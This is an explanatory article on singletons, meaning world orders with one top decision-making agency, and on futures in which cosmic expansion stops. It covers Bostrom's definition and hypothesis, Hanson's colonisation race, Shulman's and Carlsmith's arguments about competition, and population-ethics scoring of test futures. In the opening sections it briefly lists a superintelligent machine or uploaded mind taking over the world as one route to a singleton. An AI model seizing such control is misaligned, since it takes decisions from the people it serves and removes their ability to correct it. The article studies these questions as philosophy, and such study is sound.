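# Singletons and futures in which expansion stops

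## What a singleton is and what it means for expansion to stop

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s to discuss humanity's long-run future. A world government strong enough to face no rival would be a singleton, and so would a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human mind) that nobody could overrule. Unlike anyone today, a singleton could decide whether the civilisation that began on Earth settles other stars and galaxies or stays small for good.

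In this debate, expansion means settling places beyond Earth or using the matter and energy there, especially beyond the solar system. A halted future is one in which civilisation survives but permanently stops expanding. How bad that would be depends partly on how much civilisation could physically reach, and partly on what makes one future better than another.

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. The top agency he describes can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Territory matters most for expansion, because an agency that allocates it beyond Earth decides who, if anyone, gets other star systems.

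Whether an agency counts as a singleton depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to interfere. Several singletons can exist in one universe as long as none can ever affect another. So a world government that let colonists leave and govern themselves would stop being a singleton once the colonists could resist it.

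Bostrom's examples of singletons are more varied than the definition suggests. They include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence, provided no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. An "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, would also qualify if it made itself superintelligent and took over the world.

Two further examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. A moral code could also produce a singleton if everyone adopted it and it were detailed enough to steer the whole of society towards common goals. Suppose the code requires followers to favour one another, and they can check who complies. Once enough people have adopted it, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code spreads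 to everyone.

A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. A liberal democracy contains millions of people who pursue unrelated goals under one set of laws, and a singleton could do the same on a larger scale, with its inhabitants or their representatives choosing its policy. A superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, keeping the peace and leaving everything else alone. Bostrom warned against picturing a singleton as a large human bureaucracy, rigid and always extending its powers, though some would be like that.

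In all these cases, the singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, described this requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

Because the definition of a singleton is so broad, "the singleton decides to stop expanding" could describe several very different events. A dictator could order a stop, or a republic could vote for one. A singleton made of shared values has no institution that could do either, so its expansion would stop only if nearly everyone came to want it to stop.

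### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also put forward a hypothesis about the future, which is that the intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually come together in a singleton. He called it an open question and thought it more likely true than not.

Bostrom began by noting that people once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it ends with one organisation at the top. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence could all make a single authority easier to establish. A group that gained a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. People might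 also come to want a singleton if global problems grew worse and nothing else could solve them. He pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

But he also wrote that widespread cryptography would make centralised control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if its risks outweighed its benefits.

The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons because it is a single case and its last step differs in kind from the earlier ones. City-states merged under pressure from rivals, but a world state would have no rivals. The argument from a decisive lead is stronger because it requires only one breakthrough and an owner willing to use it. The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it first appears, since "eventually" sets no deadline and the definition covers anything from a tyranny to a shared ethic. Accepting the hypothesis therefore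 leaves open what the singleton would do about space.

A singleton that forms while everyone still lives on or near Earth can decide for all of them whether to expand, but one that forms later has to bring in settlements that may be thousands of light years apart. Bostrom thought a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, and a permanent halt to expansion would need something like that stability.

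### How expansion can stop

Expansion might never begin. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, a 2021 paper on what an empty sky implies about human survival, defines *q* as the probability that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to expand across the cosmos. It splits this into *q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂, where *q*₁ is the chance of surviving until the technology exists and *q*₂ is the chance of expanding, given survival. A *q* of 5% could mean that 95% of civilisations die out early and the rest all expand, or that all of them survive and 95% never expand. The sky would be equally empty in both cases, but they differ enormously in value, because most civilisations are dead in the first case and alive, though small, in the second.

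Expansion might instead start and stop at natural boundaries. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes three stopping points: the planet, the solar system and the galaxy. Each is a place to pause because using more of one level's resources looks much easier than moving up to the next. The available power rises greatly with each level. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the Earth, the whole Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Milky Way's stars emit about 4 × 10³⁷. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

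Expansion can stop without any authority deciding that it should. In a model by Landis, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises, settlement percolates through the galaxy like water through coffee grounds. Colonists can travel only a limited distance, and each colony may or may not choose to found others. If the chance that it does falls below a critical value, settlement stops and leaves large regions empty, possibly most of the galaxy.

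A civilisation might also postpone expansion, and it would lose little at first by doing so. As space expands, about three galaxies a year move out of reach by Ord's estimate, but that is only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. After a billion years the loss is around 20%, and after ten billion it is around 80%. After about 150 billion years only the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it by gravity) remains reachable. A pause of ten thousand years for reflection therefore doesn't count as a halt here, provided it ends, but a postponement that is renewed forever does. Bostrom later classed some permanent halts as existential catastrophes, under the names permanent stagnation and flawed realisation.

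Finally, machines might be able to settle space even if humans cannot. Ord thinks that journeys lasting millions of years would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that, past a certain threshold, self-running industry in space makes some form of expansion rational even where fast settlement by biological beings is not. It predicts that this expansion will be slow and quiet. If this is right, people could stay on Earth for ever while their machines spread through the galaxy. Whether to call that a halted future depends on whether the machines count as part of the civilisation, and on whether any of them have lives that can go well or badly.

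### Being unable to expand and choosing not to

A civilisation that stays at home may be unable to leave, or may choose not to. The "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", a concept from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), helps to separate these cases. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* defines a set of capabilities as above the threshold if and only if a wise singleton that had them could go on to take over much of the accessible universe, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. A singleton here is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is patient and alert to existential risks, the risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

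The threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence is enough, and so are some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. This is because the definition assumes an agent that has no enemies and never blunders into disaster, so it can spend a million years inventing whatever it lacks. Humanity today is intelligent enough but lacks the unity and patience. If a singleton with at least human abilities never left the solar system, either it was unwise and ruined its chances, or it chose to stay.

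That conclusion depends on the engineering being possible. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the most detailed case that it is. It describes taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and on the paper's assumptions it takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire small self-copying machines at every reachable galaxy. With a 30-gram payload, the launch option that needs the most energy would use about six hours of the Sun's output. On arrival, each machine would build copies of itself and send them to the stars of its new galaxy.

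The 30-gram payload is speculative. Armstrong and Sandberg argued for it by analogy with seeds and acorns, and no one knows how to build one. They also assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task. But the argument does not depend much on the payload. When they replaced it with a 500-ton machine modelled on a design from 1980, the worst case rose to 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very short compared with a billion years.

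Another doubt comes from *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. To explain why humans see no aliens, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggested that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent species. On this view, fast growers collapse, and those that last grow slowly. This is a reason to doubt the rush outward that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, but it doesn't rule out slower expansion. Haqq-Misra and Baum allowed that slow growers may be able to colonise space but not have filled the galaxy.

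### How much there is to reach

Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. The Sun itself has around five billion years left before it swells into a red giant. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so a civilisation that stays in the solar system has less time, as well as less space, than one that spreads to other stars.

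Cosmology sets an outer limit on expansion. The stretching of space is accelerating, so light sent today will never reach the farthest galaxies. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same horizon at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift measures how much the stretching of space has lengthened a galaxy's light. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond this horizon, the encyclopedia notes. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe are still within reach.

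Ord counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies, while Armstrong and Sandberg count about 4 billion for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light. Two differences in method explain most of the gap.

- Ord measured how far light itself could get. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the stretching of space slows them, so they get only about 13 billion light years. That roughly halves the volume.
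- Armstrong and Sandberg counted only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe. Ord used a newer survey that implies about 400 billion, and he rounded his result up from 17.5 billion.

The number of galaxies that probes can reach depends heavily on their speed. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes reach only 116 million. Ord notes that a craft could extend its range by stopping along the way and accelerating again to keep its speed up.

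Stars are a better unit than galaxies, since including faint galaxies adds few stars to the count. Ord puts the number of accessible stars between 10²¹ and 10²³. *A Map of the Universe*, an earlier survey, gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that human radio signals will ever pass. A round figure of 10²² is the middle of Ord's range on a logarithmic scale. These estimates assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration of the universe's expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough, there would be no limit on the number of accessible stars.

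The number of possible lives is far less certain. A passage of *Superintelligence*, reproduced in the post *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, assumes that a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, each home to a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or 10³⁷ if a tenth of all 10²² stars have such a planet. Bostrom thought that minds running on computers would raise the total to at least 10⁵⁸.

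### Theories of value and five test futures

Numbers like these can't show which future is better without a theory of what makes a future good. On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. On a person-affecting view, a future is better or worse only insofar as it is better or worse for particular people, and on most versions creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Egalitarian views hold that equality of welfare, or of power and standing, matters in itself. Critical-level views resemble the total view but count only wellbeing above some positive level, and subtract any shortfall below it. Bounded views limit how much value a future can have, so extra good lives eventually add almost none.

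We can compare these theories by applying them to the same five imaginary futures. Wellbeing is a score for a whole life. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 80 is excellent. A life at 800 is ten times as good as one at 80, and probably requires a mind very different from a human one.

| Future | Who lives after today's people | People alive today |
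|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10¹⁸ lives at 80 | Survivors at 80 |
| Equal expansion | 10²⁸ lives at 80 | Survivors at 80 |
| Unequal expansion | Everyone in Halt, plus 10²⁸ lives elsewhere at 800 | Survivors at 80 |
| Crowded expansion | Everyone in Halt, plus 10³² lives elsewhere at 1 | Survivors at 80 |
| Extinction | No one | Die soon |

In Halt, 100 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a hundred years. Halt is based on the "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. That utopia has the same population, living free and wonderfully happy lives, but its people can choose to live beyond Earth, an option Halt removes.

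The larger populations are conservative by the standards of the literature, since 10²⁸ lives is only a million for each accessible star. Equal expansion differs from Halt only in the number of lives. Unequal expansion and Crowded expansion leave Halt's population unchanged and add people far away, who are much better off in Unequal expansion and much worse off in Crowded expansion. People alive today who survive fare equally well in all four futures that avoid extinction, so they account for none of the differences among those four.

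## Competition for space and the case for a single controlling agent, 1998–2012

Much of the early case for a singleton rested on the fear that if many independent groups could reach the stars, none of them would decide how settlement went, and the fastest might take almost everything. The model behind this fear came from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998).

Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, not arguing for world government. He thought astronomers relied too heavily on intuition about how advanced societies behave. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis, for example, had argued that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, and that they would fill the galaxy with stable, highly ethical societies. In Hanson's model, whoever spreads fastest takes the frontier, whether or not they are ethical.

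### How the race fixes what settlers do

The model treats space as nearly empty apart from "oases", such as stars, where a colony can find resources. Settlers travel in "seeds", each of which lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so the first seed to land at one gets it. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving, and that settlers want different things and are free to pursue them.

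Each colony chooses what kind of oasis to aim for, how long to stay and build before launching, and how far, how fast and how heavily armoured its seeds will fly. A longer stay yields more resources and therefore more seeds. If *R* is what the colony has gathered, *F* the cost of a launch site and *C* the cost of each seed, the number of seeds is

*N* = (*R* − *F*) / *C*

Most seeds die on the way, from internal failures or from hitting dust and cosmic rays. If a colony sends out *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the flight, it founds *G* = *N* / *A* new colonies on average, provided the oases ahead are free.

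Suppose that every hop covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years, and that one seed in 100 survives. A patient colony waits 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds and founds ten colonies, so its line of descent advances 10 light years every 120 years. A hasty colony waits only 50 years, then launches 100 seeds and founds one colony, but its line advances 10 light years every 70 years. After 8,400 years the patient line has many more members, but it has advanced only 700 light years, while the hasty line has advanced 1,200 and is alone at the frontier.

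Hanson's general result follows the same logic. As long as each frontier colony founds more than one successor, some colonies can give up a little of that surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and pull ahead without dying out. So the leading edge moves at the greatest speed for which *G* is at least 1. Settlers there use the strategy that achieves this speed, and on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another.

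The founders' wishes do not affect the result of this calculation. They may have wanted wilderness parks or a slow and careful spread, but descendants who act on those wishes fall behind and find the best oases taken. The resulting way of life can prevail without anyone wanting it, as long as it is the fastest and there are enough generations for the slower ones to disappear.

This is also why colonies use up so many resources. If a colony launches a million seeds and one survives, nearly everything it built has gone into seeds that failed. Armouring the seeds takes still more. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it raises survival odds of one in a trillion to one in a million, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. Settlers who fall behind the frontier also strip what they can and hurry after it, if they keep their ancestors' preferences.

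Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Despite the phrase "burning the commons", some resources might survive, because collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long to be worth a racer's time. A slower wave of settlers with different preferences might use those resources later. Hanson acknowledged that he had barely considered slower waves, and he left property rights, cooperation among colonies and drifting preferences to future work.

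### A government that lasts a million years

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson described life at this frontier a million years from now. Settlers have almost no luxuries, because any resources used for comfort could have gone into faster growth or better seeds. He thought they could still find value, nobility and happiness, much as people living at subsistence level have throughout history. He neither recommended this future nor warned against it. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

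Hanson also described the opposite case, in which a strong and stable central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist works to prevent deviation in neighbours, in descendants and even in their own future selves. If the standard personality wants slow colonisation, colonisation is slow. This example is very close to a singleton. The government, or the personality it had spread, would have to control people many light years away for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, and passing a law on Earth wouldn't be enough to do that.

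Whether coordination can work depends on timing. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, a group that breaks away can't get far, because richer and more advanced ships will overtake it. Once growth slows, everyone has about the same technology, and pursuers limited by the speed of light can't catch a group with a good lead. Hanson therefore thought that coordination had to take hold during a crucial era, which starts when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible. After enough varied colonists have gone far enough, neither threats nor rewards from the centre can control them.

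In his earlier model, timing makes this harder for a would-be singleton. If the risk in flight is constant, frontier settlers do best to wait to launch until growth at home begins to slow. Leaving therefore becomes attractive at roughly the time the centre begins to lose its power to punish those who leave. A would-be singleton that hasn't secured control by then may never get it.

The 2008 paper also suggested that the region behind the frontier need not stay burnt out. A line of settlers can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to people who remain at oases far behind the frontier. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could fight off invaders with far fewer resources than the invaders used. Those who stayed could therefore rebuild and repopulate the region, and it would become lively and full. How they used it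 would depend on the habits their ancestors had happened to bring with them.

### Four problems for a singleton to solve

Bostrom used Hanson's model in his case for a singleton. He listed four coordination problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could prevent arms races, which could end in extinction and are costly even without war, and a race to colonize space. He wrote that Hanson's model predicts a burning of the cosmic commons whenever there is no singleton, but this is a stronger claim than Hanson's own. Hanson's prediction depends on free entry, varied settlers and many generations of competition, and he gave only modest odds that all of these would hold together.

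The third problem was extreme inequality. One state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technology and use it to seize enormous resources or harm everyone else. The winner might then become a singleton, which is what Bostrom proposed as the solution. He answered that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This argument supports setting up a fair authority early, but not one that wins power in a race.

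The last problem was harmful evolution. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that competition among intelligent beings could keep producing complex and capable organisation while eliminating everything people care about. Minds that spend time on play or friendship might be outcompeted by minds that only work. Consciousness itself might disappear if unconscious systems could do the same jobs with fewer resources. A singleton could reshape what Bostrom called the fitness function, changing which traits succeed, for instance by taxing activity that serves only growth and subsidising lives worth living.

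None of these is an argument against expansion. A singleton could solve the race for space by allocating star systems in an orderly way, and everyone could then expand without waste. In terms of the five test futures, Bostrom worries that competition would turn something like Equal expansion into something like Crowded expansion, or into a universe where no one has a life worth living. But a singleton powerful enough to keep expansion orderly could also stop it.

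### What goes wrong when there is only one

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be dangerous. When one state among many goes bad, the others limit the damage. A stagnant country may fall behind its competitors or face intervention from abroad. Some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology eventually reaches it, and reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures, so the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A singleton could reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but only if it were good to begin with.

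He also mentioned the burden of extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while strong opponents remain. Trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a world tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it safer. Its officials would find "avoid all change" a much easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens us". Founding colonies that might one day become rivals is an obvious change to avoid, and Hanson himself later argued that rulers may forbid colonisation.

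A supporter of Bostrom's singleton therefore has to compare a civilisation degraded by competition with one under a bad ruler whom nobody can remove. The comparison depends a good deal on how much damage competition does.

### Expanding first and living well later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued that competition might destroy very little. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and create little welfare or even misery. In Shulman's view the Locusts would not necessarily win, although they might seem bound to because the Eudaimonians stop to enjoy what they have.

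But the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn to making good lives. The only thing their probes need to carry that Locust probes don't is an instruction to make this switch.

Shulman estimated how much that instruction would slow a probe. Any self-copying probe needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to this data. Since the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, a gap of a hundredth of a light year. That is too small to matter beside the random effects of meteorite impacts and uneven distances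 between stars.

In an endless universe, over a trillion trillion light years, faster probes would get around the slower ones and enclose them. But the accessible universe is finite, which limits the distance over which selection can favor faster probes. Mutation is also a smaller threat than it is for animals, because computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

In Shulman's account, the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed early in the race, wherever this brought more galaxies within their reach than it consumed. Extra speed would be worth less as unclaimed territory ran out, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies. Hanson accepted the argument provided the Eudaimonians had enough foresight and self-control, and noted that patience should be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

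If the Eudaimonians hold half the frontier, they end up with roughly half of everything, so the loss from a Locust rival is about half, not nearly all. This weakens the case for a singleton as a defence against waste. Competition also changes the case for restraint, because a civilisation with rivals has to expand before it stops to reflect. A lone civilisation loses almost nothing by pausing for a million years. If the Eudaimonians paused that long with Locusts 10 light years away, they would lose nearly every unclaimed star around them within a few thousand years, and eventually almost everything else.

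How far Shulman's conclusion holds depends partly on the method of travel. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts this with the long-range launches that Armstrong and Sandberg described, which take few generations and use limited resources. Fewer generations leave less time for the fastest strategy to crowd out the others. But the paper adds that those launches were not designed for maximum speed, and that competition within a civilisation might push it towards a different strategy.

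The other uncertainty is how much faster a civilisation can expand by burning more of its resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, imagined Locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Over 10 billion light years, a 1% advantage becomes a lead of 100 million light years, easily enough to enclose a neighbour. To keep up, the Eudaimonians would have to burn their galaxies as well, and would have much less left for good lives. Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers only the weight of the instructions, so it doesn't settle what happens if burning resources gives a real gain in speed.

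Carlsmith also pointed out that agreement can't solve this. In an ordinary race, all the parties would prefer to go slower, so they gain from a treaty that everyone can trust. Locusts like burning resources and have nothing to gain from such a treaty. The remaining option is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful, which could mean limits on reproduction, technology or space settlement. He found this kind of prevention frightening, but still thought the best futures would need a good deal of it.

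The plan to race first also suits some values better than others. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, an essay on selection among space-faring civilisations, argues that the plan works poorly for agents whose main concern is suffering. One reason is that the fastest way to expand might involve a great deal of suffering. For a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering, no later use of the galaxies could make up for that.

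### When competition would not decide the future

Assadi put these arguments into a more general form. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming, though no one had decided that the world should go this way.

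He names three conditions that could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If none of them holds, he finds it hard to see what would stop competition from taking over. This gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

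Someone who gives each of these conditions a probability of one half has to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get that lower bound below 1%, they would have to be about 80% confident that each condition will hold if the earlier ones fail. The figure is only a lower bound because a world government might exist and still allow competition to continue.

Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have existed for only a tiny part of the time Earth has left. The world government Hanson imagined would therefore be a brief episode unless it changed what came after.

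Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day. They policed the system themselves. Sovereign states also succeeded in limiting CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. For larger agreements, Assadi considers reliable lie detectors, money held in escrow, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce a deal. He doubts that technology will necessarily favour honesty. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide sabotage in the code of software for inspecting nuclear weapons, and the winner made a tiny amount of nuclear material pass for a warhead.

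Even so, Assadi suggests that it may be better to promote multilateral coordination than world government, because a world government risks global tyranny. He leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be.

Strong defence would let a society ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. Cosmic expansion will isolate groups of galaxies from one another over tens of billions of years, and whoever controls a group of galaxies by then will be safe from outsiders. Assadi credits Shulman with the first argument that a civilisation could compete hard until it reached such safety and pursue its own values afterwards. Doing so would mean giving up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future, and he isn't sure people would accept that.

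Strong defences also do nothing to slow the race for territory that nobody has claimed yet. In his 2008 paper, Hanson described a ruthless race at the frontier even though he assumed that settled oases could easily repel invaders. A well-defended group could stop at its own border and live there as it liked, but stopping everyone would take a world government or an almost universal agreement.

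## Total, average and critical-level views: how much is lost by stopping, from 2003

A singleton that kept civilisation small would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Depending on the theory of value, this would be the loss of nearly everything that matters or no loss at all. The case that it would be a near-total loss began with an argument about delay.

### The premises of *Astronomical Waste*

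Every second in which nobody settles the stars has a huge cost, according to Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. His argument has four premises:

1. The stars are already burning, and almost all of their energy supports nobody.
2. A civilisation with very advanced technology could reach many of those stars and use their energy to support people.
3. Those people would have lives worth living.
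4. Each good life adds its own value to the world, no matter how many others there are or when it takes place.

If all four hold, delaying settlement costs as many good lives as the stars could have supported in the meantime.

To estimate that number, Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore power 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the supercluster could power 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a person can exist in a computer, Bostrom also considered 10 billion biological humans around each star, which gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

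He thought it safe to assume that these lives would be worth living. Most people think that lives today usually are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. But a civilisation that could provide good lives might not do so. Hanson's frontier settlers, for example, spend almost everything on the next launch.

Rival theories reject the premise that each life adds its own value. Bostrom didn't need that premise in full. Someone who also values diversity, which may increase more and more slowly as a population grows, would reach a similar conclusion as long as a significant part of what they value keeps adding up. He also thought the argument would still hold if future goods were discounted somewhat, but the discount rate has to be very low. At 1% a year, 10²⁸ lives ten thousand years from now count for less than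 a single life today.

### Delay and permanent loss

Despite this case for haste, Bostrom advised utilitarians to put minimising existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Roughly, if the stars can support people for a billion years, an extra 1% chance of getting all of that time is worth ten million years of it. He gave a different answer for those who care only about particular people, since anyone alive today might not survive a long delay.

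The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay shifts the later part of the curve to the right, which removes a thin strip of area. A permanent halt flattens the curve, which removes all the area between the flat line and the path the curve could otherwise have followed.

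A delay may not lose us even the thin strip. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of arriving sooner depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If dying stars and receding galaxies set the end date, a late start permanently reduces the time available. But if civilisations tend to destroy themselves a fixed time after gaining some technology, a late start also postpones the end and so loses nothing.

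Even when the loss is real, it is small as a share of the total. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejected a "desperate rush" towards other galaxies because they slip out of reach so slowly. If the 10²⁸ excellent lives in Equal expansion are spread evenly among the reachable galaxies, and one part in five billion is lost each year, a year's delay loses 1.6 × 10²⁰ points of wellbeing. Halt contains half that much over a billion years. So on the total view, a six-month delay loses as much value as Halt ever contains, but only one part in ten billion of the value of Equal expansion.

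Bostrom's exchange rate of ten million years for one percentage point assumes that waiting is safe. If a waiting civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year, ten thousand years of waiting would cancel the percentage point it had gained. A singleton that accepted the total view could wait much longer, but only if it could make the risk much smaller and keep later generations able to leave.

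Bostrom (2013) also argued for patience in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. People may be badly confused about which outcomes are best, so it is valuable to keep options open while their judgement improves. He described even a delay of several million years as "brief". This reasoning supports a pause but counts against a permanent halt, which would remove the option of expanding later.

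### How much a halted future contains

The 2013 paper also estimates how many lives are at stake, first on Earth alone and then across the accessible universe. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for as long as it stays habitable, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of about a century each.

Bostrom estimated that biological humans throughout the accessible universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, assuming that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. For simulated minds, he estimated at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He assumed the same computing speeds as in the 2003 paper, an average stellar lifetime of five billion years, and no new star formation.

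These estimates are very rough. Bostrom's inputs for the biological figure imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ accessible stars, about 300 times fewer than the 10²² used for the test futures. In his 2014 book, he estimates about 10³⁵ biological lives from at most 10²⁰ stars. At a century each, that is 10³⁷ years of life, 1,000 times the 2013 figure, largely because he assumes one habitable planet for every ten stars. But an error of that size hardly affects the comparison with staying on Earth. The 10¹⁶ lives on Earth amount to 10¹⁸ years of life, one part in 10¹⁶ of even the lower biological estimate.

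A halted future is still enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom noted that, even ignoring space and software minds, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. So the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on ever leaving Earth. Halt, which has a hundred times the population of his Earth-only estimate, contains 10¹⁸ excellent lives. But it would need a good deal of luck or care, because a civilisation must keep its average risk of extinction below about one in a billion a year to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years.

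Bostrom quoted a 1984 thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that helps to show how a future can be enormous and still a tiny share of what was possible. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second destroys all future generations. On the total view, the bigger difference among Extinction, Halt and Equal expansion is similarly between the last two. Going from Extinction to Halt saves 10¹⁸ excellent lives, and going from Halt to Equal expansion adds ten billion times as many.

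Stopping later reduces the loss only slightly, unless the stop comes very late. Bostrom wrote that even a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Forethought calculates that, if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

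### Three ways of scoring the test futures

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives a formula for each of the main theories. Let *n* be the number of people who ever live, *w* their average wellbeing and *c* a critical level of wellbeing. Then the value of a future is

- *n* × *w* on the total view
- *w* on the average view
- *n* × (*w* − *c*) on a critical-level view.

With the critical level at 10, the five test futures get these scores:

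| Future | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 80 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Equal expansion | 8 × 10²⁹ | 80 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
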